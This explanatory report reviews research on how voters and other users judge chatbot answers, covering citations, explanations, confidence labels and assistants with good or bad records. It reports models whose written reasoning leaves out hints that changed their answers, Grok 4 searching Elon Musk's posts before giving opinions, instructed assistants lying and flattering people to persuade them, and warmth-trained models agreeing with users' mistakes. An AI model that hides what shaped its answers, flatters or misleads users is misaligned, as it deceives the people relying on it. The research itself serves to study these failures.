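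If the election office's website gives the same registration deadline as the chatbot, a voter can rely on that date wherever the model got it. The origin of an answer matters more when a chatbot sums up a debate over immigration. Each claim may have a sound source, but the links don't show which arguments the model left out or what in its training led it to emphasize others. The Saarland interviewee who complained of not knowing the chatbot's training data would not learn about it from the links.

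### When a citation helps

The links in Li and Aral's experiment did little to help users calibrate their trust, since a bad link barely lowered it. Citations that show users the evidence itself have done better.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such citations on claims about how people use shopping websites. If a chatbot claimed that 31.3% of visitors abandoned their carts, users could hover over the figure to see that 67.3% added something to a cart and 36% went on to the checkout. In two experiments with 90 people each, participants saw claims with these citations, with computer code or with no explanation. In the first, every claim was correct, and people rated claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. In the second, some claims were wrong, and people rated the wrong ones as less accurate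 with citations than with code or no explanation.

Trust therefore moved in the right direction both times, though in separate experiments and on a subject few people feel strongly about. The citations also made checking much easier than a link does. A chatbot could do the same for a voting deadline by showing the relevant sentence from the election office's website beside the date. Readers could then spot a date the model had copied wrongly, but not a mistake on the cited page itself, like those the *Washington Post* found on some voter-guide websites.

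Telling people that an answer has no source can also help them judge it. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed 21 online workers pairs of answers, one deliberately worse, and asked which they trusted more. They then showed the same pairs with accurate information about each answer's sources or gaps, including notes such as "The response has no traceable origin". Participants chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without this information and in 165 with it. Six people provided 180 of the 300 comparisons, so the result may not hold more widely. Commercial chatbots also seldom label their answers as untraceable.

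The same participants often ignored sources when they considered a question subjective, and one wrote that this was why they did not care about citations. This is partly reasonable, because a link to a manifesto can settle whether a party promised to cut fuel taxes, but not whether cutting them is a good idea. However, a chatbot that cites the manifesto for the promise and then recommends the party may look as though it has a source for the recommendation too.

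## Do explanations help users tell right answers from wrong ones?

When a voter asks a chatbot whether a state allows voting by mail, the reply usually includes a few sentences of supporting detail. In experiments, explanations like these have mostly made people accept more answers, including wrong ones. They might also let readers judge an answer without opening a link, but there is much less evidence that they help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

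### Right and wrong answers, with and without reasons

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of how people use details such as explanations in AI answers. In one, run in June 2024, 16 people thought aloud while answering three questions each with ChatGPT's help, such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. ChatGPT's first response was right in 34 of the 48 cases and wrong in 13. Participants ended up agreeing with 33 of the 34 right responses and 9 of the 13 wrong ones. Their confidence was around 6 on a 7-point scale whether the response was right or wrong.

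Participants said that fuller explanations made them more willing to rely on ChatGPT, and they grew suspicious when it contradicted itself. One response stated that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and also that each had hosted twice. Participants then repeated the tasks with suggested follow-up requests such as "Explain step by step". They changed their answers in only 3 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19.

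In August 2024, Kim and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw one response from an invented chatbot called "Theta". Some responses contained only the answer, while others added an explanation, three links or both. Every participant saw each of these four kinds of response twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

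| What Theta's response contained | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages the share of right answers that people accepted and the share of wrong answers they rejected. An answer counts as accepted if someone's final answer matched Theta's, though some people would have chosen it anyway. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right, which is probably why participants accepted unexplained wrong answers more often than unexplained right ones.

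Kim and colleagues found that explanations led users to reject fewer right answers (underreliance fell from 32.8% to 21.8%) but also to accept more wrong ones (overreliance rose from 78.2% to 82.8%). Agreement seemed to rise more for right answers than for wrong ones, but they did not report a significant difference between the two increases. Links raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, and this difference was significant.

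That is a better result for links than Li and Aral found, probably because these links were all real and relevant and could settle the question. Participants opened at least one in about a quarter of cases, though 189 of the 308 never did. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link still got the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so the links may not explain the whole gap.

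Explanations can still leave people better informed if the chatbot is usually right. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted the same way, they would have given the right answer 72% of the time with explanations and 63% without. The gain would come from people accepting more of the chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong. Explanations would therefore do harm on questions the chatbot gets wrong, such as one about a recently changed voting deadline.

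### When the explanation contradicts the answer

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One was for the answer that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share just under half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Without an explanation, they accepted about 73% of wrong answers.

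Contradictions therefore roughly canceled the extra overreliance that explanations caused, but about seven in ten people still accepted an answer that the next few lines disproved. This result comes from only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so the experiment can't show whether a contradiction would also make people less likely to accept a right answer. If newer models contradict themselves less often when they are wrong, readers will have fewer such warnings.

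### Answers with no reasons at all

Leaving out the explanation made participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment warier. When Theta gave a right answer without an explanation, 71.4% wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28.2% when it included one. One person wrote that the lack of an explanation made the answer "too hard to trust". People still accepted most unexplained answers, perhaps because they had little other information to judge them by.

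Older experiments with voice assistants show how much unexplained answers can sway people who know little else. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked 1,138 American voters to choose between the two main candidates for prime minister in Australia's 2019 election. Hardly any of the voters knew the candidates. They read short neutral biographies and stated a first choice, then picked questions from a list, heard a simulated Amazon Alexa answer them, and chose again.

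Most participants heard answers that favored one candidate. One answer, which cited no source more specific than "recent media reports", said that this candidate wanted a stronger relationship with the United States while his opponent wanted more trade with Russia and China. Other participants heard the same answer with the names swapped.

A single biased answer raised the number of votes for the favored candidate by 43.8%, so a candidate who started with 50 votes out of 100 would end up with about 72. The increase was 59.5% after four biased answers and 65.8% after six. Only 4.9% of those who heard one biased answer complained of bias, compared with 40.7% of those who heard six. When one of the six answers favored the other candidate, complaints fell to 7.1%, and votes for the favored candidate still rose by 50%.

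These shifts are weak evidence of how many votes a chatbot could change in a real election, where most voters already know the parties and hear from other sources. Participants had no reason to suspect a false answer and nothing at stake. Epstein and colleagues did not test answers that included reasons, so their experiments can't show whether leaving reasons out made the answers more or less persuasive. The experiments do show that a one-sided answer can persuade people without reasoning or links, and that few people notice the slant when they have only one answer to judge.

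### Why reasons persuade

An explanation is useful evidence only if it looks more convincing when the answer is right than when it is wrong. This can be written as

odds after reading = odds before × (chance of a convincing explanation if the answer is right ÷ chance of one if it is wrong),

where the odds are those that the answer is right. Suppose a chatbot gives nine right answers for every wrong one, and 90% of its right answers come with a convincing explanation. If only 45% of its wrong answers do, a convincing explanation doubles the odds from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1. If 90% of its wrong answers do too, the odds stay at 9 to 1, and anyone who becomes more confident has made a mistake.

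On a 7-point scale for how well a response justified its answer, participants gave Theta's explanations without links an average of 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues had produced the explanations for both by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct. When a request assumes a particular conclusion, a language model can produce details that support it. Most readers would have needed to know the subject already to catch a mistake in these details.

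Explanations can also mislead by leaving something out. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one moral judgment each, with the AI's reasoning about a picture and a short text. They left some of the reasoning intact, added a single kind of flaw to the rest, and asked participants whether the reasoning they saw contained an error.

| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
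|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing a step or key fact | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradicting itself | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Containing invented details | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People missed most of the omissions even though the researchers had asked them to look for errors. Omissions were also the most common flaw in the reasoning the researchers collected from six models, and in the answers about voting rules in the ISD audit.

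Trust closely followed agreement with the AI's verdict (a correlation of 0.82). People who reported an error tended to trust the system less, but the correlation was weaker (−0.45). These correlations can't show whether people who agreed with a verdict read the reasoning less critically, people who spotted an error were less inclined to agree, or both. Confident wording made people less likely to report an error but did not change how much they said they trusted the system. Moral judgments resemble policy debates more than Theta's trivia questions do, because both often lack an agreed answer to check.

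### Showing the full reasoning, or both sides

Many newer chatbots run on reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Some chatbots display these steps, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show a summary instead. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether either helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. They gave high school graduates eight problems from a notoriously hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with a model's answers, half of them wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

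The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five versions. The share of wrong answers accepted can be calculated from the results they published.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

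Palod and colleagues conclude that only showing people arguments on both sides helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Showing both sides was also the only version that clearly reduced overreliance in the sample, but in a group this small, a six-point difference is about six judgments. People who saw the full reasoning judged just as many answers correctly (60.4%), because they accepted more of the right ones. The summary, which is the closest version to what most users see, made almost no difference.

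The idea deserves a larger test, particularly on politics. A chatbot that recommended a party could also list the strongest reasons to doubt the recommendation, such as an issue on which the user disagrees with the party. Users would then have something to check that a one-sided explanation leaves out.

Other experiments show why researchers need to measure more than stated trust. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that links a chatbot's claims about scientific papers to evidence. The interface lowered trust among 26 users but did not significantly change how much they relied on the chatbot. Some had little time to edit the chatbot's work, and the study was too small to rule out a modest change in reliance. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations did increase reliance but did not improve people's decisions.

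### How users imagine a chatbot works

Nine of the 16 people in Kim and colleagues' first study took ChatGPT's explanations as a more or less accurate account of how it had reached its answers. Some got this impression from the step-by-step layout, and others from the links, which seemed to show where the information had come from. Several participants with technical knowledge disagreed. One said that ChatGPT had been trained to produce text that looks like an explanation because people find that useful.

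*Where Information Comes From*, an interview study by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), found similar ideas among regular chatbot users in the United States and India. Many spoke of chatbots "thinking" and "reading", sometimes only as shorthand. But most also assumed that a chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to, so its answer must match them. One called chatbots "nothing but a library", and another thought they could not be biased because they have no opinions.

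Interviewees mostly checked an answer when it felt wrong or the stakes were high. People who check only surprising answers miss plausible errors, including ones they already believe. An American in CNTI's *Case Studies* used Gemini to find out what would be on the ballot and was reassured by being able to check its answers, but almost never checked them.

When interviewees did check, they most often compared two chatbots. This can catch a mistake that only one of them makes. But in the ISD audit, five of six models gave the same wrong deadline for fixing a mail ballot in Arizona, so 10 of the 15 possible pairs would have agreed on the wrong date.

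### Testing whether stated reasoning is faithful

Stated reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a path from the question, through the written reasoning, to the answer. Something in the question can also affect the answer directly, through a shortcut that the reasoning never mentions. Users and researchers can't detect such a shortcut by reading the reasoning, so researchers plant an influence and look for signs of it.

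Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used 498 multiple-choice questions and 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favors it.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

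A model may switch its answer from B to C after reading a hint that the professor favors C. If its reasoning then gives only scientific arguments for C, it omits something that changed the answer. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Young reports that Chen and colleagues found faithfulness rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. Young's own average was 69.7%, with models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, which was in both studies, so the higher average doesn't show that models became more faithful between them. Young used more explicit hints and broader judging criteria, and DeepSeek-R1 itself may have changed.

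The rates also depended on the type of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 53.9% of those attributed to a professor, and 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. With a second grading method, the rate for the professor hints was 97.3%, so the size of these differences is uncertain. Under both methods, models sometimes left out of their reasoning a hint that had changed their answer.

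Users may see even less of what influenced an answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words related to the hint. When a model followed a hint, such words appeared in its reasoning but not its answer 55.4% of the time, and in neither 11.8% of the time. Word searches are crude, since a model can refer to a hint indirectly or use a word like "source" for another reason. Still, someone who read only the answers would have missed most of the acknowledgments.

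These were exam questions with planted hints, so the percentages can't be applied to chatbots' answers about politics. Faithfulness, like the origin of an answer, matters little for a deadline that an election office can confirm. It matters more when a chatbot recommends a party, because no official page can confirm the recommendation and users must judge it mainly by the stated reasons.

### Grok's searches for Elon Musk's views

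In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released the reasoning model Grok 4. The programmer Simon Willison asked it to say in one word whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and published the reasoning it displayed in *Grok* (Willison, 2025). Grok searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject, wrote that it was checking whether his views would "guide the answer", and answered "Israel".

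Journalists saw the same behavior on other questions. eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, a report from the news agency AFP, describes Grok's response when asked whom it supported for mayor of New York. Grok looked at polls, searched Musk's posts and found that his latest ones didn't mention the race. It then cited proposals by the Democratic candidate, Zohran Mamdani, but added that some could conflict with "Elon's vision". Grok did not refer to Musk in most of AFP's tests. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* reports that TechCrunch also reproduced the behavior on several contentious issues.

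The display revealed a search that a one-word answer would have hidden. It was better evidence than a model's usual account of its reasons, because a search is an action with results that others can inspect. Willison could open the list of 10 web pages and 19 posts that Grok had found. Asking Grok directly was much less informative. When AFP asked whether it was programmed to consult Musk's opinions, Grok replied that this was "not a default or mandated step".

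That reply may have been literally true. Willison got Grok to print its general instructions and found nothing about Musk. The instructions for controversial questions were to search for sources representing all sides. Willison's best guess was that the model connected itself with xAI, and xAI with Musk, when someone asked for its opinion. In the Daily Herald's *Musk’s latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul’s views before answering questions*, the computer scientist Talia Ringer offered the slightly different explanation that Grok might be treating a question about whom it supported as one about whom xAI's leaders supported.

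On July 15, xAI gave an explanation close to Willison's. It said the model reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinions, then looked for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. This was the company's account of its own product, and xAI had not published the technical report that usually accompanies a new model.

The display also couldn't show whether Musk's posts changed the answer. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". Two runs aren't enough to separate the effect of the posts from chance. A researcher would have to ask the question many times with Musk's posts available and many times without them, much as Young did with hints.

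The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI changed Grok's instructions to have it answer from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Users could then check whether Grok still searched for Musk's views, but they couldn't check whether those views still influenced its answers. In an experiment in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), researchers assigned a model a political identity and told it to keep that identity out of its reasoning. The identity still affected the model's decisions, even though the reasoning no longer mentioned it.

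## Do users notice an assistant that is always wrong?

People who can't judge an answer by its explanation or its links might still judge a chatbot by its record. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with assistants that were right every time, half the time or never. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely less on assistants that made mistakes. Without that feedback, they followed an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row about as readily as one that had been right four times.

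### Five conversations with an adviser

In all four experiments, participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. One question was which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward (it moves forward too). The questions were hard, and participants in the first two experiments got 49% right, about what they would have got by guessing. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%.

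Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The advisor was usually a language model instructed to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. The first four conversations established its track record. However accurate it was, it agreed with the participant's own answer in two of them and disagreed in two, so participants couldn't judge its accuracy by how often it agreed with them. In the fifth, it always disagreed, and the researchers counted how many participants switched to its answer.

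| Experiment | Adviser | Correct answers shown | Switched, if adviser was right in all four earlier conversations | If right in two | If right in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Language model | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Language model | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Language model | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | Language model | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
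| 3 | One-line hint | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |
| 4 | Language model | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4 | Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

The percentages in Experiments 1 and 2 are high partly because the fifth question was one that the participant was very unsure about. Jones and colleagues assumed that someone with confidence *c* in an answer (from 0 to 1) would switch by chance with probability (1 − *c*)/2. At the average confidence of 21% in Experiment 1, that is about 40%. The assistant that had been wrong four times persuaded 61% of participants, even though they had seen the correct answer each time.

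Experiment 3 was a harder test because the fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer, so everyone who followed it gave up a correct one. The researchers also randomly assigned the 420 participants to see the correct answers or not, whereas Experiments 1 and 2 had taken place at different times with different people.

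The figures that Jones and colleagues emphasize (67% against 21% with feedback, 48% against 38% without) all come from Experiment 3. The first difference is far too large to be due to chance. The second is not statistically significant. With only 97 people, a gap at least that large would appear about 35% of the time even if the assistant's record made no difference, so it doesn't show that a bad record makes an assistant more persuasive. Experiment 2, where the three figures were almost identical, gives no sign of that either.

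Feedback also made participants more likely to accept an error from an assistant that was usually right. In Experiment 3, an assistant that had been right four times persuaded 67% of participants to abandon a correct answer if feedback had confirmed its record, but only 38% if they had received no feedback. A good record is a reason to trust an adviser, but it doesn't show which answers will be wrong. Since chatbots are more reliable on basic election facts than on local or recent rules, a voter who checks a few easy answers and finds them correct may become more likely to accept a wrong deadline.

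### Rejecting a claim without doubting the assistant

Participants who got no feedback noticed some of the errors. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, when the assistant disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. Afterwards, they also estimated that the always-wrong assistant had made incorrect statements more often (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). But by the fifth conversation they relied on the two assistants equally, so rejecting particular claims had not made them warier of the assistant itself.

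Participants' prior knowledge probably explains the difference. They felt very sure of their answers to the first four questions, but not to the fifth. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that when participants were 50% confident, a language model arguing for the truth had an advantage of only about 1 percentage point over one arguing for a falsehood. At 90% confidence, the advantage was about 17 points. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they have little to compare the answers with.

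Confidence is an unreliable guide too, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

Even people who recognized a bad adviser sometimes followed it. In Experiment 1, participants who received feedback rated their likelihood of following the always-wrong assistant's advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% had just followed it in the experiment. They also couldn't tell why it was wrong. They rated an honest mistake and an instruction to mislead as almost equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), although the researchers had told it what to argue.

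### Trust starts high

Most people followed the assistant from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to rely on it more as it proved reliable. In Experiment 4, 83% switched to the language model's answer the first time it disagreed with them. In Experiment 1, the rate for the assistant that was right half the time fell from 77% in the first conversation to 54% in the fourth as participants saw its mistakes. In Experiment 2, where participants got no feedback, the rates showed no clear trend.

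The researchers' conclusion that people lose trust in language models but do not gain it is a little too strong. Reliance started at 83%, so it had little room to rise. In one comparison that accounted for how often the assistant was arguing for the truth, a perfect record raised the rate from 74% to 90%, though the increase fell just short of statistical significance in a second version of the analysis.

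*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, gives a more hopeful account, in which users gradually learn from experience how far to trust a model. The two accounts are compatible if that experience sometimes includes feedback. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula soon sees whether it works, but users may learn very little from answers that nobody checks.

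### Human advisers and one-line hints

In Experiment 4, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65% of the time. A perfect record helped GPT-5 a great deal but had no clear effect for human advisers.

The human advisers were ordinary online recruits, not experts, and had to defend an assigned answer, often on subjects they didn't understand. Even when that answer was correct, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. Their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's.

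Nobody told participants whether their adviser was a human or an AI, so the result also doesn't show that people prefer advice labelled as AI. About half of those talking to a human thought it was an AI, and this belief made no detectable difference to whether they followed the advice.

The one-line hints in Experiment 3 only stated an answer. They persuaded 17% of participants overall, compared with 42% for conversations, so the assistant's arguments added a great deal. But with feedback, people learned to ignore bad hints too. They seem to have treated the assistant's answer like a reading from a sometimes faulty gauge, which they could do without any rapport with the assistant.

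### Flattery, and who resisted

The researchers used a language model to label the tactics in each conversation. When the assistant disagreed with someone, flattery was the tactic most consistently associated with persuading them. The odds of persuasion were about 2.5 times as high when the assistant's first message complimented the participant's intelligence or reasoning. The assistant may have flattered people who already seemed receptive, though the analysis adjusted for signs of receptiveness in the participant's opening message. An experiment would have to assign flattery at random to show whether it makes people easier to persuade.

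People who enjoy effortful thinking (psychologists call this need for cognition) resisted best, but only by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation on the scale. Participants who rated themselves as knowing more about physics, logic or probability answered more of the original questions correctly, but they were no harder to persuade.

### Warmth, personal details and agreement

A friendly tone may affect whom people believe, even though it isn't evidence of accuracy. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. For some participants, the same answers came with emojis and an opening "Amazing question!" Participants could search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

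When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high for the warm version. The effect was nearly as large for right answers and for all answers together, though both estimates fell just short of significance. If warmth has an effect, it probably makes people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

The web search did not solve the problem either. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 visited none. The chatbot's accuracy had no detectable effect on whether people looked, so they seem to have been following existing habits.

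The same team then tested warmth together with personal details in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). They asked 407 people in Britain whether to approve a flood-protection budget that experts had recommended for a fictional city. An assistant running on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and participants decided again. The assistant used the same arguments for everyone, but its tone was either warm or neutral, and it either did or didn't include analogies drawn from the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

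Neither warmth nor personal details had a detectable effect on trust or on the final decision. An assistant that used only one of them lowered confidence in the experts by about 7 points less, on a 100-point scale, than the plain version did, while an assistant that used both was about as persuasive as the plain version. The researchers suggest that compliments and personal references may have looked like attempts to persuade, but did not test this.

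In every version, including the one with the plain assistant, between 54% and 60% of the participants who had first approved the budget later rejected it. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it later approved it. No group decided again without talking to an assistant, so the experiment can't show how much of the shift the assistant caused. Participants also had nothing at stake. Those who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly considered the assistant less competent but were more likely to follow it.

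Agreement has a clearer effect on trust than warmth does. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 people discussed a topic such as space exploration with GPT-5, which was instructed to argue for or against it. People found the assistant more trustworthy and more competent when it shared their opinion, even though the same model, with the same abilities, argued both sides. Giving it a personality like the user's had little or no effect on these ratings.

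A user who trusts a model because it is kind and agrees with them may even be responding to signs that it is less reliable. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained to sound warmer made more mistakes, especially when the user had stated a mistaken belief.

### From physics puzzles to politics

The no-feedback result comes only from psychology students at one American university, who answered questions about balloons and coin flips with no reward for being right. Experiment 4 recruited a wider range of adults but gave all of them feedback. The five conversations took place in one session, with an assistant that was often trying to mislead. Jones and colleagues say it is unclear how far their results apply to politics, where people hold strong views.

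An experiment suggests that at least part of this result also holds for political news. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot about each one, and then rated the headlines again. The chatbots searched the web and gave the right verdict on 80% to 91% of headlines, depending on the version. Nobody told participants which verdicts were wrong.

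| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Average change in trust, first study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust about as much as a right one raised it. People were harder to convince that a false headline was true, so their own judgment offered some protection. The errors were the chatbots' own rather than planted by the researchers, and may have involved unusually confusing headlines. The study showed that wrong verdicts swayed people who had no way of knowing the verdicts were wrong, but it didn't test whether anyone learned from a chatbot's track record.

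Politics may also differ from the puzzles because voters can judge a chatbot against their own beliefs. Jones and colleagues cite earlier research in which people learned, without feedback, which advisers were good by giving more trust to those who confidently agreed with them. This works if people's own confident beliefs are mostly right. The new experiments ruled this out by design, since participants were wrong on half of the first four questions. That makes the experiments a harsher test than everyday life on subjects people know well. On divisive political questions, however, the same method would lead voters to trust whichever chatbot shares their mistakes.

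Some errors in election answers eventually come to light, as when officials turn away a voter who missed the registration deadline. But this feedback often comes too late to help with that election, and the next one may be years off. Other errors about checkable facts stay hidden, such as the outdated witness rule that could lead a Minnesotan to give up on an absentee ballot. Voters can check such facts on the election office's website, but most people were hoping to avoid that effort.

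Users will never be told the right answer to many other political questions. Economists may disagree about a chatbot's account of what a tax cut would do. A voter who took a chatbot's advice on which party to support can later see what that party did in office, but not whether another would have served them better. On such questions, a chatbot can't build up the kind of record that participants learned from in Experiments 1 and 3, however often people use it. Voters would need some other sign of when to doubt it, such as a label showing how certain an answer is.

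## Confidence labels and warnings

Voters rarely find out whether a chatbot's answer was right, so any indication of how much to trust it would have to come with the answer. It might be a phrase such as "I'm not sure", a label or percentage under the text, or a general warning about AI. Experiments show that people respond to all of these. But in the largest test of labels, "high confidence" increased people's belief in wrong answers as well as right ones, and people can't tell from a general warning which answer to doubt.

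### What a model's probabilities show and its wording hides

The probabilities a language model uses to write an answer contain some information about whether the answer is right, but users normally see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of that information reaches users. They gave GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 multiple-choice exam questions and took the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. For trivia questions, they asked GPT-4o whether its own answer was true and used the probability of "true". 122 Americans read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

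For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Participants also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may partly explain this. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right, so people used to better answers would naturally expect too much. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants had so much trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

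The researchers then varied the wording and length of the explanations for another 179 people. Participants gave lower estimates when an answer began "I am not sure" and higher ones when the explanation was long, though the extra length did not help them spot errors. When Steyvers and colleagues counted only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, participants' estimates were closer to the truth and distinguished better between right and wrong answers. They calculated this from existing ratings, and no participant used a chatbot designed to match its wording to its confidence.

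Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not help participants answer more exam questions correctly. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the correct one, and few participants knew the subjects well. A voter who reads "I'm not sure about this deadline" is better off, because they can check it on the election office's website.

### Calibration error and what it misses

Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. To measure how far a model falls short, researchers group its answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

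expected calibration error = Σ (group's share of answers × |average confidence − accuracy|).

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about voting and labels each answer either 90% or 60%.

| Label | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 15 points |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 points |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 percentage points.

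This chatbot gave 69 right answers in total. If it labelled every answer 69%, its calibration error would be zero, but the labels would be useless for deciding which answers to check. Users who followed them would be no better off than Ben in the earlier example. A useful label also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

### The trouble with "possible" and "definitely"

Words are an imprecise way to express confidence. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a review of research on expressing uncertainty, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) report that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. The stakes also affect how people interpret these words. In one experiment the review cites, people thought "possible" deafness was more likely than "possible" insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common. People also hedge to be polite, so a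 listener may discount a hedge that was meant seriously.

Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial models and found calibration errors of up to 44%. In some cases confident and hedged wording matched accuracy perfectly, but in others the confident answers were wrong more often than the hedged ones.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Each model answered 7,494 exam questions in each language and included an expression of confidence with its answers. Across the five languages, 15% of GPT-4o's most strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 39% and 49% for the two Llama models. GPT-4o was at least slightly more accurate when it sounded sure, but the Llama models were not.

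The researchers also recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three language pairs (English with French, German or Japanese). Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

| Language | GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | Strongly worded answers people relied on | Both: wrong and relied on |
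|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.3% | 66.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 16.0% | 54.5% | 8.7% |
| German | 15.4% | 61.9% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 14.9% | 78.9% | 11.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two, which come from different sets of questions, so it is only a rough estimate of the risk. The estimate also assumes that people can't tell which answers are wrong, which was true here because they never saw the answers.

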